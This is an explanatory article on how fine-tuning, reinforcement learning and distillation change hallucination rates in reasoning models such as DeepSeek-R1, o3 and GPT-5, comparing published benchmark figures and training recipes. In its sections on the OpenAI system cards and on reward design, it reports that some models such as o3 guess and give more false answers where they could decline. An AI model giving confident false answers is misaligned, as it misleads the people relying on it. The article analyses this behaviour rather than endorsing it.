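# How fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation change hallucination in reasoning models

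## How reasoning models are trained and how their factual errors are counted

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers first train it on a very large body of web pages and books to produce a *base model*, then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained further to write a long *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 series made the approach prominent in 2024, mainly through its results in mathematics, science and programming.

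A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model gives as fact. Researchers disagree about whether long reasoning traces reduce hallucination by giving models room to check their statements. DeepSeek and OpenAI, two developers of reasoning models, reported opposite results in 2025, and Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, still found researchers divided. This is partly because the term "reasoning model" covers models trained in quite different ways, and partly because researchers count factual errors differently.

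### Four recipes and one model family

The simplest training method is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's weights so that it reproduces each response token by token. They do this by minimising cross-entropy, which for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Cross-entropy is about 0.1 for a token given a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 for one given a probability of 0.1. The calculation is the same for a step of algebra and a date of birth, so training pushes up the probability of both.

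*Cold-start fine-tuning* is SFT on long reasoning traces to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning that follows is usually *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which needs no example responses. The model samples answers to a problem with a known result, a program checks each final answer, and the update makes the answers that passed more likely. *Distillation* means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. For reasoning models, this is usually SFT on the teacher's traces.

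The Chinese company DeepSeek released a family of models in January 2025 that contains all of these. The accompanying report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying RLVR directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without fine-tuning it first. In each update the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the later revision of the report. The traces grew much longer without anyone asking for length, but they were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese halfway through.

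R1 itself went through four stages:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long traces. It produced most of these by sampling R1-Zero, keeping outputs with a correct final answer and a readable layout, and having human annotators and another model rewrite them in a more natural style.
2. RLVR followed, much as for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping the trace in one language.
3. DeepSeek sampled new traces from the resulting model and kept only those with correct answers, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, including writing, translation and factual question answering, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set, starting again from the base weights.
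4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The revised report labels the checkpoints from the first three stages Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. It gives benchmark scores for each, including scores on factual benchmarks, so readers can see the effect of each stage.

The six R1-Distill models are smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the 800,000 samples from stage 3 and applied no reinforcement learning, although it noted that doing so would probably improve them considerably. Distillation is popular because it takes little compute and works well at small scale. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with RLVR alone for over 10,000 steps scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same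 size.

| Recipe | Training | DeepSeek example | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-only training | RLVR | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Full pipeline | cold-start fine-tuning, then RLVR | R1 (two rounds of each) | DeepSeek-V3-Base |
| Distillation | SFT on a teacher's traces | R1-Distill | Qwen and Llama models |
| Fine-tuning stage by itself | cold-start fine-tuning, before any RLVR | R1-Dev1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base |

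The last column gives the *starting model*, from which a given stage of training begins. It is the fairest baseline for judging what that stage did. For R1-Zero, the starting model is V3-Base, not DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that people could use. The two smallest distilled models start from Qwen2.5-Math, which was already specialised in mathematics, so comparing them with general Qwen2.5 models of the same size mixes the effect of distillation with the effect of that specialisation.

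Cold-start fine-tuning and distillation can be the same operation. DeepSeek fine-tuned both V3-Base and Llama on the same 800,000 samples. Fine-tuning V3-Base produced R1-Dev3, which went on to reinforcement learning, while fine-tuning Llama produced a finished distilled model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes a similar first stage in the "Think" line of Olmo 3, an open model family. That line begins with distillation, through SFT on about 2.3 million traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and continues with preference training and RLVR. The recipes differ in what follows the initial fine-tuning, and in practice also in model size, since developers tend to distil into small models and run the full pipeline on large ones. A factual gap between R1 and an 8-billion-parameter student is therefore weak evidence by itself about the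 effect of the missing reinforcement learning.

### From a checked answer to a change in the model

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second large model to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. GRPO drops that model and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of G answers, and answer number i receives a reward R_i, which is 1 if the final answer matches the known result and 0 if it does not. The *advantage* of that answer is

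A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rewards of the whole group. A positive advantage makes all the tokens of an answer more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and a clipping rule keeps each update small.

If two of eight sampled answers are right, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one answer were right, it would get about +2.65 and the other seven about −0.38 each, so a right answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the sampled answers are right.

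If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so every difference from the mean is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) No answer becomes more or less likely, and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all eight are right. This is a nuisance on hard problems, where most sampled answers earn 0, as *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a GRPO variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

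DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero also included a part for correct formatting, so a group of wrong answers could still push the model towards better formatting, though not towards the correct answer. Li and Ng (2025) explain in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that if a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, its expected reward and gradient are both zero, so training doesn't change it. If the correct answer never appears among the samples, RLVR has no direct way to teach it.

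### Why training on mathematics could touch facts at all

Very little of this training is meant to improve factual recall. Of the roughly 800,000 fine-tuning samples, 395,285 concern mathematics and 211,129 concern code, together about three quarters. The reinforcement learning data include 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 15,000 logic problems and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. The science questions, mostly in chemistry and biology, presumably reward some recall. Still, it is reasonable to guess that such training leaves a model's memory for award winners and album dates unchanged.

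Training that improves a language model's algebra may also change its recall of facts such as album dates, because both depend on the same weights. Hu and colleagues collect evidence that supervised fine-tuning lowers performance on tasks unlike the training data, and that reinforcement learning afterwards recovers part of the loss, though never all of it once the fine-tuned model has overfitted. It is less clear how much of this loss is real forgetting. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared how far different training recipes move the weights and concluded that forgetting alone does not explain the hallucinations they found.

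Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Olmo 3 checkpoints and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, on 15 tasks that included news summaries, story writing and questions about common misconceptions. After SFT on reasoning traces, the Think model had lost an average of 62% of the base model's diversity, with losses on all 15 tasks. Suppressing the trace did not restore the diversity, which suggests that the loss comes from changes in the weights and not only from writing at length. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept about 93% of its diversity. Lower diversity does not necessarily mean more factual errors, since a model could give the same correct answer 16 times. But the result suggests that training on a narrow set of reasoning data also affects tasks outside its subject.

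Training can also change how a model responds to factual questions, even if the stored facts stay the same. A reasoning model tends to write a trace before answering a question about a date, just as it does for an equation, and the trace could lead it to the right answer or a wrong one. Training may also change how often the model declines to answer. DeepSeek kept only correct responses when it built its 600,000 reasoning samples, which excluded answers of "I don't know". And when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer.

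### Right, wrong and refused

That last possibility is the reason to keep three measures separate. *Accuracy* is the share of factual questions that the model answers correctly, the *error rate* is the share it answers wrongly, and the *refusal rate* is the share it does not answer. All three are shares of all questions asked, so they add up to 100%. Some researchers instead divide by the number of questions attempted, which gives a different figure and sometimes a different ranking.

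The error rate comes closest to hallucination as defined above, because it doesn't count refusals, which contain no false claims. Many studies report accuracy instead, including Yao and colleagues, who treat a fall in accuracy as a rise in hallucination. This is safe when a model answers nearly every question. Otherwise, a fall in accuracy could come from more false answers or from more refusals, and false answers can increase even when accuracy rises.

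An invented example with 100 questions shows how:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| After training | 38 | 57 | 5 |

Suppose the model's answers to the 60 questions it attempted before stay the same, but it now also attempts 35 questions it used to refuse, getting 8 right and 27 wrong. Its accuracy rises by 8 points, and its error rate nearly doubles. The same answers would look like an improvement to a developer who reports only accuracy and a decline to a critic who counts false statements.

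Scores that combine correct answers and errors can give conflicting results about whether a model has improved. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, suggest an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the invented example, the F-score rises slightly, from 37.5 to 39.0, despite the 27 new errors. They acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and offer an alternative that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of one point, the model's score falls from 0 to −19. The size of the penalty depends on a judgement about how bad a false answer is, so no single value suits every user.

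In the tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku but gave more than four times as many false answers. Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of questions correctly and 19.6% wrongly, and did not attempt the rest. GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% correctly and 90.5% wrongly.

### SimpleQA and TriviaQA

Most of the evidence on the factual accuracy of reasoning models comes from *closed-book questions*, which a model must answer from memory, without documents or search. Studies repeatedly use two sets of these questions.

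SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, has 4,326 short questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, each with a single indisputable answer. The writers kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has about 95,000 questions and answers written by trivia enthusiasts. The questions come with documents because the dataset's purpose was to test reading comprehension. Researchers who study hallucination ask the questions closed-book, meaning without the documents.

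SimpleQA is much harder than TriviaQA. Models that answer fewer than one in ten SimpleQA questions correctly often get more than half of TriviaQA right, so a small drop on SimpleQA can be a large share of a model's correct answers. SimpleQA grades an answer as incorrect if it names the right footballer and then hedges with a wrong one. It grades advice to look the answer up online as not attempted, so "refusal" covers more than "I don't know".

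Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have problems such as ambiguous wording or conflicting sources. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found incorrect labels, near-duplicates and an uneven spread of topics, and cut the set to 1,000 questions. Given these flaws, a one-point difference between two models on the original set is probably too small to be worth explaining.

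Tests that use short questions can also miss errors that models make in longer answers. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions singly and as part of longer requests, and found that the answers often disagreed. For example, a model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong when writing about his life.

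## Conflicting reports from DeepSeek and OpenAI

DeepSeek built R1 and its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base weights, so comparing the two is a reasonable first look at how reasoning training affects factual accuracy. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, against 24.9% for V3. The gap of about 225 questions is too large to be sampling noise, and DeepSeek took it as evidence that R1 handles factual queries well. Independent researchers have since compared the same two models.

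V3 did better than R1 on a similar test in Chinese, *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024), with 68.0% correct against 63.7%. The test consists of short factual questions that are easy to grade. DeepSeek said R1 scored lower mainly because it refused to answer some of the questions after safety training in its last round of reinforcement learning. Without that training, DeepSeek said, R1 could score over 70%.

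### DeepSeek's scores at each stage

The revised report also has scores for the intermediate checkpoints. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 24.9 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 66.4 | 58.8 | 64.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 | 68.0 |

R1-Zero, which had reinforcement learning and no fine-tuning, scored as well on SimpleQA as the finished R1. Dev1, which had only the cold-start fine-tuning, scored 12.5 points lower than R1-Zero. Both started from V3-Base, but DeepSeek gives no score for V3-Base, so it is unclear how much of the difference is a loss from fine-tuning and how much is a gain from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised Dev1's score from 17.8% to 28.2%. Dev3, which DeepSeek fine-tuned again from the base weights, scored the same as V3,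 so R1's whole advantage over V3 on SimpleQA appeared in the final round of reinforcement learning.

That same round lowered the Chinese score by 3.2 points, which fits DeepSeek's explanation only loosely. Dev3 was already slightly behind V3 before the safety training, and no checkpoint reached 70%. For DeepSeek's estimate to hold, refusals must have lowered R1's Chinese score by more than six points, and the rest of the final round must have raised it by more than three. That is plausible, since the English score rose by 5.2 points in the same round. It would be odd, though, for safety training to cause so many refusals in one language and have no visible effect in the other. Refusal rates would settle the question, but DeepSeek didn't publish them for either test.

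Without refusal rates, readers can't calculate how often R1 gave a false answer. If V3's refusal rate on SimpleQA was at least six percentage points higher than R1's, R1 gave more false answers than V3 despite its better score. On the Chinese questions, R1 gave fewer false answers than V3 despite its worse score if R1's refusal rate was at least five points higher.

### o1, o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI did publish error rates. In April 2025 it released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, with a *system card*, a document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. The card (OpenAI, 2025) compares both models with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. It gives each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate". If both figures are shares of all questions, the remainder is the share that the model did not answer.

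| Test | Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Not answered (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |

The last column assumes that both rates are shares of all questions, although OpenAI describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. The two rates cannot both be shares of attempted answers, because they would then add up to 100%, and o1's PersonQA rates add up to 63%. But the hallucination rate alone may be a share of attempted answers, in which case o1 left about 44% of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 about 12%. On either reading, o3 answered far more often than o1.

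OpenAI said that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. The PersonQA figures are consistent with this. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. About 75% of o1's attempts were right, but only 41% of the net additional answers were. This is roughly what would happen if o3 had about as much factual knowledge as o1 but guessed more often, because the questions o1 did not attempt were presumably harder. The figures don't prove this, because o3 may also have got some questions wrong that o1 got right, and OpenAI did not publish results for individual questions.

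The effect is much smaller on SimpleQA, probably because o1 already attempted about 91% of those questions and had little room to answer more.

With a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, o1 scores 31 points on PersonQA and o3 scores 26. If the penalty is below about 0.7 points, o3 scores higher.

A tendency to guess explains o4-mini's results less well than o3's. The smaller model attempted fewer PersonQA questions than o3 but still gave more wrong answers. OpenAI had expected it to do worse because smaller models have less knowledge of the world.

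The two developers' reports therefore conflict less than they first seem to. Accuracy is the only measure both published, and on SimpleQA it rose in both cases. Only OpenAI also published errors, which rose too. DeepSeek compared a reasoning model with a chat model, whereas OpenAI's o1 and o3 are both reasoning models, so the rise in errors between them cannot be the effect of adding reasoning training to a model that had none.

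The news story *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5 gave PersonQA hallucination rates for two ordinary chat models, 19% for GPT-4.5 and 30% for GPT-4o. That would put o1, at 16%, below both chat models and o3 slightly above GPT-4o. The figures come from two different cards, and OpenAI may have changed the test or the models in between.

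Outsiders cannot check these results because PersonQA is internal to OpenAI. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) could find no further details of it and doubted that the jump from 16% to 33% deserved the dozens of headlines it received. The news story also lists results from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that counts unsupported statements in summaries of about 1,000 documents. GPT-4o scored 1.5% and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.8%. The models were given the documents to summarise, so these low rates are little guide to how accurately they recall facts from memory.

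### The GPT-5 system card

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which combines several models behind one interface. The main ones are a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has results for SimpleQA, run without web search, but none for PersonQA. The unanswered share is again calculated from the two published rates.

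| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Not answered (%, calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |

The most striking change is from o4-mini to its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, both small reasoning models. The newer model declined to answer about half the questions, which cut the error rate from 75% to 26%. Per 100 questions, it made 51 fewer attempts but gave only two fewer right answers, so accuracy alone would show a small decline. This is nearly the reverse of the change from o1 to o3, and it means that a model trained to reason at length can still decline to answer.

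o3's scores differ between the two cards, with 49% right in April and 54% in August. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models and may differ from those published at launch. A five-point shift under the same model name, on the same test, is nearly as large as R1's lead over V3, and a good reason not to string scores from different cards into a trend.

OpenAI also tested longer answers, using prompts from LongFact, which asks for detailed responses about objects or concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. The grader, o3 itself, listed the factual claims in each response and checked them on the web. OpenAI published the results for models answering without web search in the chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. In the biographies, 24.2% of o3's claims were false, compared with 5.6% of GPT-4o's and 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's.

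o3 made fewer errors than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but its share of false claims in biographies was about four times as high. The two results could therefore be used to argue opposite conclusions about whether reasoning models hallucinate more than chat models. The biography result is hard to attribute to o3 alone, because o4-mini did even worse, with 37.7% of its claims false. It is also hard to attribute to reasoning training in general, because gpt-5-thinking had the lowest rate of these four models.

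Most of the errors that o3 and o4-mini made from memory disappeared when they could look things up. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the share of false claims in o3's biographies is 5.7%, down from 24.2% without browsing, and o4-mini's is 5.1%. A test with browsing measures how well a model searches and reads much more than it measures what training did to the model's stored facts.

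That applies to OpenAI's test on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, which it ran with browsing on. The chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these results:

| Model | False claims (%) | Responses with a major error (%) | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
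| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 |

Here too o3 made more claims than GPT-4o, roughly 8.8 per response against 7.8. Its share of false claims was almost the same, but slightly more of its responses contained a major error. Per response, gpt-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims as o3 and only about a third as many false ones, so its improvement did not come from writing much less. The grader was another language model with web access, and people who checked its verdicts agreed with it 75% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the difference between gpt-5-thinking and o3 is probably large enough to be real.

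### Later system cards

OpenAI has since changed its tests more than once. The news site Aigazine reported figures from the GPT-5.2 card, again for prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT conversations. The share of claims that were false was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of responses with at least one major error was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. GPT-5.1 did worst on both measures and GPT-5.2 did best. These figures do not match those of August 2025, when GPT-5 Thinking had more false claims (4.5%) but fewer responses with a major error (4.8%), so the prompts, the grading or the model must have changed.

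OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often a model's response contained any error, and how often it repeated the flagged error. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI cautions that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that were prone to hallucination. This choice may also favour the newer model, because GPT-5.6 Sol would look worse here than on a random sample if it was one of the earlier models that made the flagged errors.

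The gap between the two models was widest when they did very little reasoning. If longer traces were the main reason for Astra's improvement, one would expect the gap to be narrowest there.

Anthropic uses different tests again. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions called 100Q-Hard correctly and was "unsure" on 12.9%. If the remaining answers were all wrong, its error rate was 27%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly. Mythos Preview also answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, which is not comparable with gpt-5-thinking's 55% on the original SimpleQA.

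### Undisclosed training stages

None of OpenAI's figures can be traced to a particular stage of training. The company describes the training of o3, gpt-5-thinking and GPT-6 Astra in almost the same words, as reinforcement learning that teaches the model to think before it answers. Yet o3 and gpt-5-thinking differ more than sixfold in their rate of false claims in biographies, so that description alone explains very little. Between o1 and o3, OpenAI could have changed the base model, the fine-tuning data, the amount of reinforcement learning or the reward for declining to answer, and any of these might have made o3 more likely to guess.

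OpenAI says it aimed to reduce hallucinations when training the GPT-5 models, both when they browse and when they rely on memory, and that it rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks. But it did not publish a version of the model trained without these measures, so their effect is unknown.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand why o3 made more false claims. Outside researchers had neither o3's starting model nor its intermediate checkpoints, so they had to study the question on models with public weights and at least partly known training.

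## Twelve released models compared by training recipe

In May 2025, Yao and colleagues tested whether training recipes could explain why DeepSeek and OpenAI had reported opposite results. They compared each of twelve released reasoning models with a counterpart that does not write long traces. Four of the reasoning models were trained with the full pipeline, three with RL only and five with distillation.

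Every model answered the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and 17,944 TriviaQA questions closed-book. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B graded the answers against the reference answers. It was also one of the twelve reasoning models being compared, so it graded its own answers and may have favoured them. Any bias is probably small, because the grader mostly had to decide whether two names or dates matched. Yao and colleagues mention the problem but leave checks with other graders to later work.

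### Accuracy on the two tests

The table shows nine of the twelve pairs. Figures are percentages of questions answered correctly, with the counterpart's score first. "Average" means the mean of the two tests.

| Recipe | Reasoning model | Counterpart | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | SimpleQA 23.8 to 28.5, TriviaQA 76.8 to 79.0 |
| Full pipeline | Qwen3-32B | the same model with thinking switched off | up on both tests |
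| Full pipeline | GLM-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | up on both tests |
| RL-only training | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | slightly up on SimpleQA, down on TriviaQA |
| RL-only training | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | its base model | TriviaQA 45.4 to 15.5 |
| RL-only training | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | down on TriviaQA |
| Distillation | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | average down |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama, 8 billion parameters | average 35.2 to 25.6 |
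| Distillation | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama, 70 billion parameters | average down, TriviaQA up |

The other three pairs fit the same pattern. Another full-pipeline model improved on both tests, and two more of DeepSeek's distilled models did worse on average.

Yao and colleagues found that R1 gained 4.7 points over V3 on SimpleQA, close to the 5.2 points DeepSeek had reported. On TriviaQA, R1 answered about 400 more questions correctly, which is also too many to be sampling noise.

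The largest change in the table is the drop for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, which answered only about a third as many TriviaQA questions correctly as its base model. It would be surprising if training on mathematics and programming erased that much trivia knowledge. Some of the loss may come from responses that never reach an answer. In one example, DeepMath-Zero repeats the same sentence until it reaches the length limit. The drop in accuracy may therefore overstate how many new false answers these models gave.

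The four models from the full pipeline were the only ones that improved on both tests. If the recipe were unrelated to the results, the chance of this would be 1 in 495, because there are 495 ways to choose four models out of twelve. That figure overstates the evidence because the models are not independent. For instance, four of the five distilled models learned from the same DeepSeek samples. The pattern is still probably not an accident, but it is harder to tell whether the recipe caused it.

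Results in the other two groups were less uniform. DeepMath-Zero gained slightly on SimpleQA and lost on TriviaQA, while R1-Distill-Llama-70B did the opposite. DeepMath-Zero's result doesn't fit the idea that reasoning training mainly damages a model's memory of obscure facts, since scores should then fall most on SimpleQA, which has harder questions.

### Mismatched baselines

Few of the twelve pairs compare a reasoning model with its starting model using the same prompts.

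V3 and R1 were both trained from V3-Base, so V3 is not R1's starting model. Comparing them helps someone choose which to use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

Qwen3-32B can answer with or without a trace, depending on a switch in the prompt (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Qwen3 Technical Report*). Yao and colleagues tested it both ways, so both sets of answers came from the same weights and the comparison does not measure the effect of training. If reasoning training had damaged the model's memory for facts, the damage would have affected both modes and the comparison could not have shown it. The improvement does suggest that writing a trace helps this model answer factual questions.

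GLM-Z1-32B has the opposite problem, because too much training separates it from the model it was compared with. According to its model card, *GLM-Z1-32B-0414*, the developers made it from GLM-4-32B-0414 with a cold start, extended reinforcement learning and further training on mathematics, code and logic. GLM-4-32B-0414 was already a chat model, trained with human preferences and reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues compared GLM-Z1 with the base model underlying GLM-4-32B-0414, so the gain could come partly from ordinary chat training.

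Yao and colleagues also prompted the models differently. They gave base models three examples, since a base model otherwise may not treat a question as something to answer. The examples also show that a short name or date is enough. A reasoning model without them has to infer the format, which could explain some of the gap.

Finally, some of the models used different sampling settings. Yao and colleagues ran DAPO-Qwen-32B at a *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, of 1.0 and the Qwen2.5 models at 0.7, with slightly different limits on which tokens the model could choose. R1 and V3 had identical settings. Running each model as its developer recommends is sensible, and the effect on short answers is probably modest, but the settings are one more difference between the models in a pair.

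### Training that the recipe names leave out

Full-pipeline models often go through further stages after cold-start fine-tuning and RLVR. Qwen3-32B had two. In one, called *thinking mode fusion*, the Qwen team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of answers with and without traces. In the other, the team trained it with reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions, using tools and answering from retrieved documents. The rewards for that last task were meant to minimise hallucination.

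Yang and colleagues measured the model after RLVR and after each of the later stages. The table gives scores with thinking switched on.

| | After RLVR | After mode fusion | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |

CounterFactQA is an internal Alibaba test of whether a model notices that a question is not factual and avoids inventing an answer. Training after the reasoning stages raised the model's CounterFactQA score by 17.7 points, while its score on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed and its mathematics got slightly worse. So at least one kind of hallucination became much rarer through training outside the full pipeline as defined here. There is no CounterFactQA score from before RLVR, so the effect of the reasoning stages is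 unknown.

The later stages also changed how thinking affected the score. After mode fusion, Qwen3-32B scored 61.3 on CounterFactQA with thinking and 64.3 without it. After general reinforcement learning, it scored 68.1 with thinking and 66.4 without it. The differences are small and the size of the test is unknown, but they suggest that which mode scores higher may depend on the training stage.

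DeepSeek's checkpoints show a similar pattern, since R1 overtook V3 on SimpleQA only in its last round of reinforcement learning. For two of the four full-pipeline models, there is therefore some evidence that broad training at the end accounts for much of the factual improvement. Broad training cannot fully explain the difference between recipes, because DeepSeek's distilled students also learned from general examples, including factual questions, and still did worse on average.

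Even reasoning stages with the same label vary a lot. The Qwen team used 3,995 problems for RLVR, whereas DeepSeek lists about 80,000 for R1. The Qwen team also removed cold-start traces that clearly relied on guesswork or whose final answer was inconsistent with the reasoning. This filtering could plausibly affect how a model later handles questions it can't answer, and it depends little on whether the developer chose fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

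### Model size and the missing R1-Zero

Two of the three RL-only models have about 7 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion. Narrow training might harm small models more. Some evidence suggests that size isn't the only explanation. DAPO-Qwen-32B got worse on TriviaQA, while Qwen3-32B and GLM-Z1-32B, which are the same size, improved on both tests. R1-Distill-Llama-70B is larger than all three and did worse on average.

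R1-Zero, which matched R1 on SimpleQA in DeepSeek's own tests, would have been the most informative addition to the RL-only group. If Yao and colleagues had compared it with V3 and found scores similar to DeepSeek's, one RL-only model would have shown a SimpleQA gain as large as R1's. R1-Zero scored slightly below V3 on the Chinese version of the test, but its SimpleQA score makes it hard to believe that skipping the cold start always harms factual accuracy. The harm may depend on model size, the training problems or the length of training.

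### Qwen3-14B and the distilled group

Yao and colleagues classify Qwen3-14B as a model that had supervised fine-tuning only. This isn't quite right. Yang and colleagues describe two phases of distillation for the smaller Qwen3 models:

1. In *off-policy distillation*, the student learned from responses that larger teachers had written, some with traces and some without. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
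2. In *on-policy distillation*, the student wrote its own responses. The teacher, either Qwen3-32B or the larger Qwen3-235B, then gave its probabilities for each next token, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them.

The second phase minimises the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the teacher gives possible next token x a probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), one common form is

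D = Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly.

As in reinforcement learning, the student trains on text it wrote itself, including its own mistakes. But this is not RLVR either, because no program checks the final answer. The student also gets a signal at every token, even on a question where all its answers are wrong and GRPO would provide none.

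Qwen3-14B still belongs in the distilled group, but its result is of little use for judging the effect of fine-tuning alone. Without it, the group contains only DeepSeek's four distilled models, which share one teacher and one set of training samples. Their results could reflect something particular to DeepSeek's data, so they are weak evidence about distillation in general.

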